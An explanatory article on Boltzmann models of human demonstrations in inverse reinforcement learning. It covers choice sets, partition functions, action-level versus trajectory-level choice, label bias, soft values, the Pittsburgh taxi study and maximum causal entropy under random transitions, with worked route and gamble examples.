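# Choice Sets and Partition Functions in Boltzmann Models of Demonstrations

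## What does a Boltzmann model of a demonstration need to be told?

Reward inference, also known as inverse reinforcement learning, is the problem of estimating a reward function from behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each step an agent takes, and a planning program can use it to search for behaviour with a high total. Writing a reward function by hand is often harder than doing the task. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give walking and driving as examples of things people do easily but would struggle to specify as a reward. An alternative is to record a person doing the task and work out which rewards would explain the recording. Such a recording, usually of one attempt from start to finish, is called a demonstration.

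Inferring rewards from a demonstration requires a model of how rewards lead to behaviour. People make mistakes, so the model can't assume that they always pick the best option. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its reward, so better options are more likely but poor ones remain possible. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) calls it the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, the field that studies how agents learn to collect reward. To turn the exponentials into probabilities that add up to one, we have to divide each by the sum of the exponentials of all the options the person was choosing among, so we must first specify what those options were.

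### Tasks, trajectories and rewards

A task is usually described as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward for each step. Gleave and Toyer's definition adds a distribution over starting states, a limit on the number of steps, and a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modeled the roads around Pittsburgh as an MDP to study taxi drivers. The states were over 300,000 road segments, and the actions were the 900,000 moves from one segment to the next at intersections.

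A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions from start to end, which in the taxi example is one trip. Its return is the sum of the rewards along it.

In reward inference the rewards are unknown, and most of the mathematics assumes that they are linear, meaning that each step's reward is a weighted sum of its measurable features. Call the weights θ (theta). A trajectory's return is a sum of rewards, so it is linear too. If φ(c) is the list of feature totals for trajectory c, its return is r(c) = θ·φ(c), the sum of each total times its weight. Discounting changes the totals but not this form. Ziebart and colleagues described every taxi route by 22 totals, such as the miles on each class of road and the number of turns of each kind. Under this assumption, inferring the reward means finding the weights.

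### From rewards to probabilities and back

Let C be the choice set, the options among which the person chose. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use a notation that keeps this set in view. The probability that a person with reward weights θ picks option c is

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β r(c)) / Z(θ, C)

where Z(θ, C) is the sum of exp(β r(c′)) over every option c′ in C. This sum is the partition function. The number β (beta) is the rationality coefficient, which sets how strongly a higher reward raises the probability of choice. At β = 0 every option is equally likely. As β grows the best option takes nearly all the probability, and in the limit a choice amounts to a set of inequalities: the chosen option has a reward at least as high as everything else in C. Standard practice, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*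 (2026), is to treat β as a fixed parameter. Since β only ever appears multiplied by the reward, fixing it amounts to choosing a unit in which to measure reward.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the exponential form from a maximum-entropy argument. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best option in C by some average amount. Many probability distributions fit that description, and the Boltzmann distribution is the one with the highest entropy, meaning it assumes the least beyond the stated shortfall. A smaller shortfall corresponds to a larger β. The derivation requires a known C, because both "the best option" and the entropy refer to it, and a base measure, which is the weight that options carry before reward is considered. It therefore supports the shape of the formula but doesn't help decide which options belong in C.

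To go from behaviour to reward, the learner (the program doing the inference) applies Bayes' rule:

P(θ | c, C) ∝ P(c | θ, C) × P(θ)

Here P(θ) is the prior, the learner's belief about the weights before the demonstration. If the person makes several choices that are independent given the reward, the likelihoods of those choices multiply.

### One drive, two sets of alternatives

An example shows how much depends on the choice set C. A driver can reach work by three routes, and a learner compares two hypotheses about what the driver wants. Under hypothesis 1, a route's reward is minus its length in kilometres. Under hypothesis 2, the driver also dislikes hills, and a hill lowers the reward by a further 3. The two hypotheses have equal prior probability, and β = 1.

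| Route | Length | Hill | Reward, hypothesis 1 | Reward, hypothesis 2 | exp(reward), hypothesis 1 | exp(reward), hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 4 km | no | −4 | −4 | 0.0183 | 0.0183 |
| e | 3 km | yes | −3 | −6 | 0.0498 | 0.0025 |
| f | 6 km | no | −6 | −6 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The driver takes d.

Suppose first that the learner assumes the choice set {d, f}. Z is 0.0208 under both hypotheses, and both give d a probability of 0.88, so the posterior on hypothesis 2 stays at 0.50, even after a hundred identical drives.

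Adding e to the set raises Z under hypothesis 1 to 0.0706 and lowers the probability of d to 0.26, because a driver who cares only about distance would usually have taken the shorter road. Under hypothesis 2, Z is 0.0233 and d has a probability of 0.79. The posterior on hypothesis 2 is 0.79 / (0.79 + 0.26), or about 0.75, and a second drive along d would raise it to 0.90. With a very large β, a single drive along d would rule out hypothesis 1, but if the set were {d, f}, it would rule out neither hypothesis.

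The driver's behaviour is the same in both calculations. The numerator is exp(−4) under both hypotheses, so all the evidence about hills comes from Z, and specifically from route e, the only route on which the hypotheses disagree. Route f hardly matters, since the posterior would be 0.77 with the set {d, e}.

Even the comparison with a driver who does not care about anything depends on C. Setting every weight to zero makes all behaviour equally good, so requiring the demonstrator to be optimal can never exclude zero weights, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. In a Boltzmann model, zero weights give each option the same probability. Hypothesis 1 explains the drive better than indifference does when there are two routes and that probability is 0.50, but worse when there are three and it is 0.33.

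Which calculation is right depends on facts about the driver's situation that can't be determined from a recording of the drive along d. For example, the hill road may have been closed that morning, or the driver may never have heard of it.

### Where the choice set comes from

Jeon and colleagues' general account of human feedback has two ingredients, a choice set and a grounding function. They treat anything a person does that carries information about reward as a choice from some set C. The grounding function maps each choice to a trajectory or to a probability distribution over trajectories. It is necessary because rewards are defined on trajectories, and much of what people do to instruct a robot is not a trajectory. The Boltzmann formula then applies as before, with the expected reward of the grounded trajectories in the exponent.

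The easy case is a comparison, where the person sees two trajectories and picks one. C contains those two trajectories, and each maps to itself. When somebody switches a robot off, C contains pressing the button and leaving it alone. Leaving it alone maps to the trajectory the robot was about to complete, and pressing it maps to the trajectory so far followed by standing still. If the person presses the button, the learner can conclude that standing still was probably better.

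The meaning of a spoken instruction depends partly on the options the speaker didn't choose. A robot that never moves complies with "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stay put would have said so. A learner can work this out if its choice set includes "stay where you are", but not if it considers the sentence alone.

For demonstrations the grounding is trivial because the person produces a trajectory directly, so the difficulty lies in specifying the choice set C. Jeon and colleagues take C to be every trajectory the person could have demonstrated. They call such a set implicit because nobody shows it to the person or records it. They describe a tradeoff in which a demonstration is informative because the person searches a space far too large to list, but the learner has to guess that space and may guess wrong.

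In simulated grids of 25 by 25 squares, Jeon and colleagues found that requesting demonstrations narrowed down the candidate rewards faster than requesting comparisons at the start. Comparisons became more useful to request later, when only fine distinctions remained. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, allowed five queries of each type and found that demonstrations left a smaller region of possible weights than comparisons, corrections or emergency stops. They attribute this to each demonstration implying many constraints at once, one for every alternative it beats. In both studies the simulated feedback agreed with the assumed alternatives, so the results show how much an implicit choice set helps when the learner has it right. Freedman and colleagues instead simulated people whose real options differed from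 the assumed ones.

Researchers disagree about what type of option the demonstrator chooses between. Larian and colleagues adopt the formalism of Jeon and colleagues, but for demonstrations they use single actions as the options instead of whole trajectories, so the driver chooses again at every junction.

### Why the partition function has to stay

The partition function is a sum over options, and it can't be dropped when comparing candidate rewards because it changes with θ. In the three-route example, it was 0.0706 under one hypothesis and 0.0233 under the other. Gammelli and colleagues write it as a function of the weights. The normalising constant in Bayes' rule is a different sum, taken over all candidate rewards, and it can be dropped because it is the same for every candidate. Confusingly, Jeon and colleagues call this constant Z.

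Fitting the model without the partition function Z would reward changes in return that have no effect on choices. For example, adding 10 to the return of every trajectory changes no one's choices, but it multiplies the numerator exp(β r(c)) by exp(10β). Z grows by the same factor, so the factor cancels when Z is included.

The gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights so as to make the demonstration more probable, shows what Z does in practice. For a demonstration d and linear rewards the log-likelihood is

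log P(d | θ, C) = β θ·φ(d) − log Z(θ, C)

The gradient of the first term is β φ(d). The gradient of log Z is the gradient of Z divided by Z. Differentiating each exponential in the sum brings down a factor β φ(c), and dividing by Z turns the exponentials back into probabilities. What remains is β times the average of φ(c) over the choice set, with each option weighted by its probability under the current θ. So

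∇ log P(d | θ, C) = β [ φ(d) − Σ P(c | θ, C) φ(c) ]

with the sum over all c in C. This is the demonstration's features minus the features the model expects, times β. Ziebart and colleagues use the same expression with β = 1. Learning raises the weight of whatever the demonstration has more of than expected, lowers the weight of whatever it has less of, and stops when the two match. When they do match, as Ziebart and colleagues note, the learner's expected return equals the demonstrator's whatever the true weights are, provided that the true reward is linear in the same features. For a fixed C the log-likelihood is also concave in θ, so there are no false peaks on which to get stuck.

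Suppose the features of the three routes are length and hills, and learning starts from hypothesis 1, with weights of −1 and 0. If C is {d, e, f}, the model's expected values are 3.36 km and 0.71 hills, whereas the driver covered 4 km and no hills. The gradient is therefore about +0.64 for length and −0.71 for hills, so the update makes distance matter less and hills matter more. If C is {d, f}, the expected values are 4.24 km and no hills. The gradient is then −0.24 for length and zero for hills, so the same demonstration makes distance matter more. Without Z, the gradient for length would be +4 at every step, whatever the weights, and the learned reward would eventually favor longer routes.

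Summing over three routes is easy, but the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. Four actions at each step give more than a trillion twenty-step sequences. The expected features also change whenever θ does, so a learner using gradient ascent must recompute the sum at every update.

Anyone who fits a Boltzmann model to demonstrations therefore has to decide which options belong in C, and how to compute or approximate the sum over them. The two decisions are easy to confuse. For their taxi data, Ziebart and colleagues summed over a fixed class of "reasonably good paths" instead of all paths below a certain length. They did this because it was much faster and limited routes that go round in circles, but it was also an assumption about which routes taxi drivers consider.

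## Did the person choose single actions or a whole trajectory?

A taxi driver crossing Pittsburgh may have chosen a complete route before setting off, which is one choice from a very large set, or chosen a road at each junction, which is dozens of choices from a handful of options each. The recording looks the same in both cases, but a learner can infer different rewards depending on which kind of choice it assumes.

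### A softmax in every state, or one over returns

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the choice in each state. Their evidence is a list of pairs, each consisting of a state and the action the person took there. The probability of an action is

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, b))

with the sum over every action b available in state s. Q*(s, a) is the Q-value, the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Researchers call a formula of this shape, exponentials divided by their sum, a softmax.

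Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise total reward and is not, for example, trying actions out to see what they do. They also assume that the demonstrator follows a fixed rule, so that the action in a state depends neither on the time nor on what the person did earlier. The probability of a whole record is then the product of the probabilities of the separate actions. Ramachandran and Amir interpret β as the learner's confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well.

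In the action-level model, each partition function is a short sum, because a junction has few exits. But the Q-values include the distant consequences of each action, so to compute them the learner has to find the best continuation after every action, and repeat this for every candidate reward.

Ziebart and colleagues use the trajectory-level model, which applies the Boltzmann formula once, to complete trajectories, so Z sums over all the trajectories the person could have taken. They set β = 1, and the examples below use the same value.

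### Three routes from A to B

Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small road map. Three routes with the same return lead from A to B. Route 3 leaves A by its own road. Routes 1 and 2 share a road out of A and separate at a later junction.

In the trajectory-level model, equal returns mean equal probabilities, so each route has a probability of one third. In the action-level model, the driver at A chooses between two roads. The best continuation is equally good on both, so their Q-values are equal and each road has a probability of 50 percent. Drivers on the shared road then split evenly between routes 1 and 2 at the later junction, so route 3 has a probability of 50 percent and routes 1 and 2 have 25 percent each.

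Suppose a learner infers rewards from many recorded trips, half of them on route 3 and a quarter on each of the other two routes. With the action-level model, it concludes that drivers don't care which route they take, because they chose the two roads out of A equally often. With the trajectory-level model, it concludes that the return of route 3 is higher than that of route 1 by ln 2, or about 0.69, because drivers took route 3 twice as often. If each kilometre of driving reduces the reward by 1, as in the earlier example with the hill, that difference is equivalent to 690 metres of driving.

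The two learners also disagree if drivers split evenly over the three routes. A trajectory-level learner then infers no preference, while an action-level learner infers that route 3 is worse by 0.69, because two thirds of the drivers took the other road out of A. If the shared road split into ten routes instead of two, the gap between the learners would be ln 10, about 2.3.

Both learners reproduce the recorded shares exactly, each with its own rewards, so more trips from A to B can't show which is right. Trips from B to A might, because the action-level probabilities differ on the way back, as Ziebart and colleagues point out. If routes 1 and 2 meet again only at B, a driver leaving B chooses among three roads at once. If the roads are also equally attractive in both directions, the action-level model gives each a third, so it predicts that route 3's share falls from a half to a third on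 the return trip. The trajectory-level model predicts no change.

### Label bias

In the action-level model, a trajectory competes for probability only with the others still available at the current state, not with those that branched off earlier. Ziebart and colleagues identify this with label bias, a problem known from research on conditional random fields (models that assign labels to sequences, such as the words of a sentence). Trajectories that pass few junctions get more probability than their return warrants, and those that pass many get less.

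The effect can be strong enough to make the worst option the most common. If the returns of routes 1 and 2 rise by 0.5 while route 3 stays at zero, the shared road has a Q-value of 0.5 at A and attracts 62 percent of the drivers. Those drivers split evenly at the later junction, so each of the better routes gets 31 percent of all drivers, while route 3 gets 38 percent. With the same returns, the trajectory-level model puts 38 percent on each of the better routes and 23 percent on route 3.

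The size of the bias can be written down. Consider a task in which every action leads to one known next state. Let L(s) be the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the Q-values in state s, and V*(s) the largest of those Q-values. Adding up the log probabilities of the actions along a trajectory gives

log P(trajectory) = return − V*(start) − Σ [L(s) − V*(s)]

with the sum over the states at which the person chose. The bracket is zero where there is only one action, and it is at most the logarithm of the number of actions. It works like a toll at each junction, highest where the exits are equally good. Route 3 pays ln 2 once and so has probability 1/2. Routes 1 and 2 pay it twice, which gives 1/4.

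Ziebart and colleagues call the consequences for reward inference undesirable, but whether they are a defect depends on the demonstrators. Someone at A who sees two roads that look equally good and picks one at random really will take route 3 half the time. The trajectory-level model also has an awkward property. It predicts that a road becomes more popular merely because more routes run along it, even if those routes differ by a single side street.

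### Soft values reconcile the two

A change to the Q-values removes the disagreement, provided that every action leads to one known next state. The Q-value of an action counts only the best continuation. Replace this maximum with the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the continuations:

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the actions a in state s

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′), where s′ is the state that a leads to

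P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

V(s) is the soft value of the state. At the destination it is zero. (For a β other than 1, multiply all rewards by β first.) The model still has a softmax over actions in every state, but the probability of a trajectory now comes out differently. Its logarithm is the sum of Q(s, a) − V(s) over the steps, and substituting the definition of Q turns each term into r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s). The state reached at one step is the state left at the next, so every soft value in the middle of the trajectory appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains is the sum of the rewards minus the soft value of the starting state:

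P(trajectory) = exp(return) / exp(V(start))

This is the trajectory-level model. The probabilities of all trajectories sum to one, so exp(V(start)) must equal the partition function Z, and the soft value of the starting state is log Z. Gleave and Toyer prove the result for any task with deterministic transitions and a fixed starting state.

In the three-route example, when all returns are zero, the later junction has an ordinary value of 0 but a soft value of ln 2, because two routes continue from it. At A, the exponentiated soft values are therefore 2 for the shared road and 1 for route 3. Two thirds of the drivers take the shared road and split evenly later, so each route gets a third of all drivers. The soft value of A is ln 3, and Z is 3.

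The cancellation works only when rewards are undiscounted. With a discount factor γ below 1, each step contributes γV(s′) instead of V(s′), and the intermediate soft values no longer cancel. Gleave and Toyer handle this by raising the probability of the action at step t to the power γ^t, but the resulting quantities no longer add up to one, so they aren't probabilities of trajectories. Work on route choice usually avoids the problem by leaving out the discount, since every trip ends at a destination.

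The equality also fails when transitions are random. In Ziebart's later model, maximum causal entropy, the person chooses actions by their soft values. According to *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), this model is identical to the 2008 one when transitions are deterministic.

Researchers who start from the trajectory-level model often write it as a rule for choosing actions. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) starts with trajectories whose probability is proportional to the exponential of their reward, then computes the log-likelihood of the demonstrations as a sum of Q(s, a) − V(s) over the recorded steps. A softmax over actions can therefore come from either model. To tell which one a paper uses, one has to check whether its Q-values are computed with a maximum (single actions)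 or a log-sum (whole trajectories).

### The Pittsburgh taxis

Ziebart and colleagues tested the two models on real drivers in 2008. They cut GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks, into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30 percent as too short, too circular or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest and kept 7,403 trips for testing. Each model had to predict the route of a test trip from its start and destination. The action-level model used ordinary Q-values, which here means the total reward of the best route to the destination after each turn.

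| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips matched over at least 90% of distance | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Action-level, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-level weights, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Trajectory-level | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

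Maximum margin planning looks for weights under which the demonstrated route beats the alternatives by a margin, and assigns no probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues report that the trajectory-level model's advantage over every other model is statistically significant on each measure.

The fourth row is the most useful for judging inferred rewards. It uses the weights learned with the action-level model to predict the highest-reward route, without a softmax. This recovers 0.44 of the 1.49 points by which the action-level model trailed in matched distance. The remaining 1.05-point gap suggests that the weights themselves were slightly worse. The data could separate the models here, unlike in the three-route example, because the learner had only 22 weights for the whole network and could not assign each road its own reward.

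In route prediction, the gain was real but small. The gap in log probability, 1.06, looks larger. With natural logarithms, it means the trajectory-level model gave a typical trip almost three times the probability. But part of this gap may come from the smaller choice set and not from the unit of choice, because a model that excludes all but reasonably good routes has more probability left for the ones drivers take. The paper's text also describes the trips behind this measure as training trips, while the caption describes them as withheld trips. And this is a single comparison from 2008, with one group of professional drivers who knew the city well.

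### What does a step-by-step decision look like?

Whether people decide as they go or plan ahead can't settle on its own which model to use, because the algebra of soft values shows that a person who decides at every junction may still produce exactly the trajectory-level probabilities. People do both. Drivers who meet a closed road and cyclists who meet a bad surface decide on the spot, which is the obvious argument for the action-level model, while the obvious argument for the trajectory-level model is that someone who knows the city compares whole routes before setting off.

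*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that infer preferences from sequences of choices. In the economic models, a person makes a new choice in every period. Each action has a value that the researcher can model, plus a shock that only the person sees, such as how the traffic looks that morning. The person always takes the action with the highest total, but the behaviour looks random to the researcher, who doesn't see the shocks.

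If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities take the softmax form. The person doesn't yet know the shocks of later periods, but knows they will come and will pick the best action once they do. The expected value of that choice is the logarithm of the summed exponentials, which is the soft value. Two roads that are equally good on average are worth ln 2 more than one, because the driver can take whichever is better on the day.

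The two models differ in what the person expects of later choices. In the soft version, the person expects them to respond to later circumstances. In Ramachandran and Amir's version, the person's choices are noisy now, but the person (or the learner's model of the person) values the future as if every later choice would be perfect and nothing unforeseen could make an alternative useful. This version suits someone who makes slips better than someone who keeps options open on purpose.

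Rawat and Rust are less happy with the usual machine learning derivation of the same formula, which adds a bonus for entropy, or unpredictable behaviour, to the reward. They see no clear reason why people should care how random their own behaviour is. They mention one interpretation, due to Matějka and McKay, in which entropy represents the effort of learning about the options, but it covers a single choice, not a sequence.

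Transport researchers call the soft version recursive logit. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) describes it as equivalent to a softmax over whole routes with an unrestricted choice set. Unlike models that treat the route as the unit of choice, it doesn't require researchers to generate a list of candidate routes first, but every attribute has to add up segment by segment. Length does this. A toll with a daily maximum does not, unless the state also records how much the driver has already paid. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) gives the general condition that the state must contain everything relevant to later decisions.

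Evidence from pedestrians suggests that some attributes don't fit the trajectory-level model. Oyama (2023), in *Global path preference and local response*, splits the reward of a street into a global part, which a walker takes into account from anywhere in the network, and a local part, which the walker perceives only on reaching the corner. Soft values are computed from the global part alone, and the local part affects only the choice of the next street. The normalising sum at each corner therefore includes rewards that the soft value leaves out, so the two no longer cancel along a route, and the route's probability is not proportional to the exponential of its return.

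Oyama fitted this model to GPS records of walks in a real city, with greenery measured from street-level photographs. Walkers responded to greenery when they could see it and did not appear to plan for it beforehand. A learner that put greenery into the return of a whole trajectory would predict early detours towards trees several streets away. When walkers don't make those detours, it would tend to underestimate how much they like trees. The finding covers one attribute in one street network. Oyama expects walkers to plan for other attributes, such as length, so the unit of choice is a separate question for each feature.

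### Which rewards can neither model tell apart?

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that softmax choices over ordinary Q-values and over soft Q-values leave the same ambiguity about the reward. In either case, a learner who knows the correct model and β can recover the reward only up to the same two kinds of change, even with unlimited data.

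The first is potential shaping, which assigns any number to each state. The reward for each step then increases by the discount factor times the number of the state the person enters, and decreases by the number of the state the person leaves. On a drive from A to B without discounting, a bonus for entering a junction is subtracted again on leaving it, so the total reward of every route shifts by the same amount and no choice probability changes. The other moves reward between chance outcomes. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, raising the reward for one outcome by 1 and lowering the other by 1 doesn't affect behaviour, because only the expected reward matters. Rewards for transitions that can't happen are unconstrained for the same reason.

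Recorded trajectories, unlike full knowledge of the person's behaviour in every state, also leave the rewards of unreachable transitions undetermined. If people instead compare arbitrary trajectory fragments with Boltzmann noise, their choices reveal potential shaping, because two fragments may begin and end in different states. These comparisons leave only the rewards of impossible transitions undetermined.

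The models can lead to different rewards even though they have the same ambiguity. In the three-route example, one learner infers a difference of zero and the other a difference of 0.69. Potential shaping cannot turn one into the other because it changes all three returns by the same amount.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study learners that assume the wrong model. They show that a learner using the action-level model with ordinary Q-values infers a reward with the right optimal behaviour exactly when the person takes every action at least occasionally and, in every state, takes the best actions most often. Ramachandran and Amir's model meets this condition for any β, as do many other kinds of noisy behaviour. People who choose by soft values may not meet it.

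Suppose that, in the three-route example, route 3 is truly better than the others by 0.3. The road shared by the other two routes has a soft value of 0.69, so a driver who chooses by soft values takes it 60 percent of the time, and an action-level learner infers that route 3 is worse by 0.39. Now suppose route 3 is truly worse by 0.3 and drivers choose by ordinary Q-values. Then 43 percent still take route 3 and 29 percent take each of the others, so a trajectory-level learner infers that route 3 is better by 0.39. Here, using the wrong model adds ln 2 to the inferred difference or subtracts it, which can reverse any true preference smaller than ln 2.

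If the reward must rank all possible behaviours correctly and not just identify the best one, Skalse and Abate find that each model tolerates an error in its own randomness parameter but no other error in the model of behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the same result for soft-value choices. Neither model tolerates the wrong discount factor either. These theorems assume unlimited data and require exact agreement, so they don't show how large the error will be in practice. Skalse and Abate also say that the negative results on discounting may disappear when the rewards come from a narrow enough class.

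### Both remain in use

Recent work models both choices of single actions and choices of whole trajectories. Transport research currently uses recursive models. For example, *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025) computes the value of each state with the log-sum, which gives the trajectory-level probabilities without listing routes. In one paper, Larian and colleagues treat demonstrations as choices of single actions but model comparisons with a softmax over the returns of two trajectories.

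This has little effect on the analysis by Larian and colleagues, which concerns the limit of very large β, where only inequalities remain. In general, the disagreement over the three routes is ln 2 / β in units of reward. It is 0.07 at β = 10 and 6.9 at β = 0.1, so the unit of choice matters most for noisy demonstrators.

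## What if chance decides part of the trajectory?

Choosing actions by soft values and choosing among whole trajectories are equivalent only when each action leads to one known next state. Roads mostly meet this condition, but weather, slippery floors and other people can make the next state uncertain. When chance affects the next state, the person chooses only the actions, and the trajectory depends on both those actions and chance.

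When chance decides part of the trajectory, a choice set made of whole trajectories no longer matches the options a person has. Someone who can keep their money or buy a lottery ticket has two options but three possible trajectories: keep the money, buy and lose, or buy and win. They can't choose to buy and win, but a Boltzmann model over trajectories treats that as an option, and a very attractive one.

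### The 2008 approximation

Ziebart and colleagues saw in 2008 that their model needed a change for random transitions, and they began by moving the randomness out of the way. Imagine that chance settles beforehand what every action in every state would lead to, and call one such list of outcomes o. Given o, the task is deterministic and the trajectory-level model applies, with a partition function Z(θ, o) that sums over the trajectories o permits. The probability of a trajectory c is then an average over lists (β is 1 here and below, except where stated):

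P(c | θ) = Σ P(o) × exp(r(c)) / Z(θ, o), summed over the lists o under which c can happen

Computing this is generally intractable. Twenty state-action pairs with two possible outcomes each already produce more than a million lists. Ziebart and colleagues therefore make two assumptions: that the randomness has a limited effect on behaviour, and that Z is the same for every o. A constant Z can move outside the sum. What remains inside is the total probability of the lists that allow c, which is the product of the transition probabilities along c:

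P(c | θ) ≈ exp(r(c)) × Π P(s′ | s, a) / Z(θ)

### A safe payment or a long shot

Suppose a safe action has a return of 5, and a gamble has a return of 10 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. The approximation gives the safe trajectory a weight of exp(5), or 148.4. Winning the gamble gets a weight of 0.01 × exp(10), or 220.3, and losing it gets 0.99. The weights add up to 369.7, so the model predicts that people gamble 60 percent of the time. But the gamble's expected return is only 0.1, and a softmax over expected returns predicts that people take it 0.7 percent of the time.

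Neither assumption holds here. Z(θ, o) is exp(5) + exp(10), or about 22,175, if the draw is going to come out well, and about 149 if it isn't. Behaviour differs too, since a person choosing from the first list would gamble 99 percent of the time and a person choosing from the second would gamble less than 1 percent of the time.

| Model | Probability of gambling | Share of gambles that win, according to the model |
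|---|---|---|
| Softmax over trajectories, without transition probabilities | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 2008 approximation | 59.8% | 99.6% |
| Average over outcome lists, before the approximation | 1.7% | 60% |
| Softmax over expected returns | 0.7% | 1% |

Real gamblers win one time in a hundred, whatever their reasons for gambling, and only the last row gives that rate. The third row is close on the first measure, but it describes someone who knows the result of the draw in advance and gambles mostly when the ticket will win.

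Suppose a learner that uses the approximation observes a person taking the safe action. It assigns equal prior probability to two hypotheses, that the prize is worth 10 to this person and that it is worth nothing. The safe action has a probability of 0.40 under the first hypothesis and 0.99 under the second, so one safe choice raises the posterior on "worth nothing" to 0.71, and five raise it to 0.99. With the softmax over expected returns, the posterior stays at 0.50, as it should, since almost anyone would decline a bad bet, including people who would love to have the prize.

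The learner makes the same mistake if it estimates the size of the prize. If the person actually chooses by expected returns, they take the safe action 99.3 percent of the time. With the other payments held fixed, the approximation reproduces that share only if the prize is worth 2.4. A robot that acted on this estimate would turn down a guaranteed 10 on the person's behalf to collect a guaranteed 5.

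### Conditioning only on what the person knows

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, replaced the approximation. They objected to the earlier approach because a person learns the state of the world one step at a time, so a future state can't influence an earlier action. Their model therefore lets the probability of each action depend only on the states and actions so far.

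The causal entropy is the sum, over the steps, of the uncertainty about each action given that history. Among all ways of behaving that match the demonstrator's average features, the maximum causal entropy model is the one for which this sum is largest. The transition probabilities enter as given facts, which the optimisation can't alter. The solution is the soft-value recursion, run backwards from the end of the task, with one change. The value of the one known next state becomes an average over the possible next states:

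Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over the next states s′

The 2008 algorithm also runs backwards, but there the corresponding line amounts to

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp V(s′)

The first line averages the values, and the second averages their exponentials. For the gamble, the first gives 0.1, which is less than the safe action's value of 5, and the second gives 5.4, which is more.

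Adding up the log probabilities of the actions along a trajectory shows how the causal model treats luck. The soft values cancelled in the deterministic case. Here they leave a remainder:

log P(actions) = return − V(start) − Σ [V(s′) − average V(s′)]

The sum runs over the steps. Each bracket measures luck, the amount by which the state that came up was better than the average state the action could have led to. The model subtracts this luck from the return. Someone who gambles and wins has a return of 10 and luck of 9.9, while someone who gambles and loses has a return of 0 and luck of −0.1. The difference is 0.1 in both cases, so the model assigns the decision to gamble the same probability whether the person wins or loses. Under the 2008 approximation, the winning trajectory is more than 200 times as probable as the losing one, so a learner would draw different conclusions from two people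 who made the same decision.

Each state also now has its own normaliser, exp V(s), in place of a single partition function. The starting state's normaliser is not the sum of exp(return) over trajectories.

When transitions are random, the gradient of the maximum causal entropy model is still the demonstrator's features minus the features the model expects, and the fitting problem is convex. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues claimed convexity only for deterministic tasks. The 2010 paper also proves a guarantee for prediction. If states arrive one at a time from a known distribution, the maximum causal entropy model has the smallest worst-case log loss (a penalty for giving low probability to what happens) among all models that predict each action from the past. A model that averages over future states as if they were already settled has no such guarantee.

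In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues compared the two models by simulating three agents chasing and avoiding one another on a four-by-four grid, where an attempted move succeeded with a probability between 0.2 and 1, depending on the agent. Each model learned from five trajectories of 40 steps and then predicted the actions in a sixth. Across six settings, the causal model consistently predicted the next action better than the older model, which averages over future states. The simulated agents followed policies that were optimal for a randomly drawn time horizon, so they weighed chance correctly by construction. The experiment therefore shows that the older model mispredicts agents of that kind, but it can't show that people behave like them.

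### Where the optimism comes from

Levine's (2018) tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, is mostly about finding good actions for a known reward, but it also derives the 2008 formula in a different way and explains what is wrong with it. The derivation subtracts a constant from the rewards so that none is above zero, then marks each step of a trajectory as a success with probability exp(r). Given that every step was a success, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the product of its transition probabilities and exp(return).

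Learning that everything went well is evidence about both the person's actions and their luck. Given that a gambler succeeded, the draw very probably came out in their favour, which is why the model's gamblers win 99.6 percent of the time. According to Levine, reading the person's action probabilities off this distribution amounts to assuming that the agent has some control over chance and incurs a penalty for using it. Ziebart and colleagues made the same criticism in 2010, describing an agent that reaches the state it wants by "paying" the logarithm of its probability. In the gamble, the penalty is ln 100, or 4.6. Subtracting it from the prize of 10 leaves 5.4, which is more than the safe 5.

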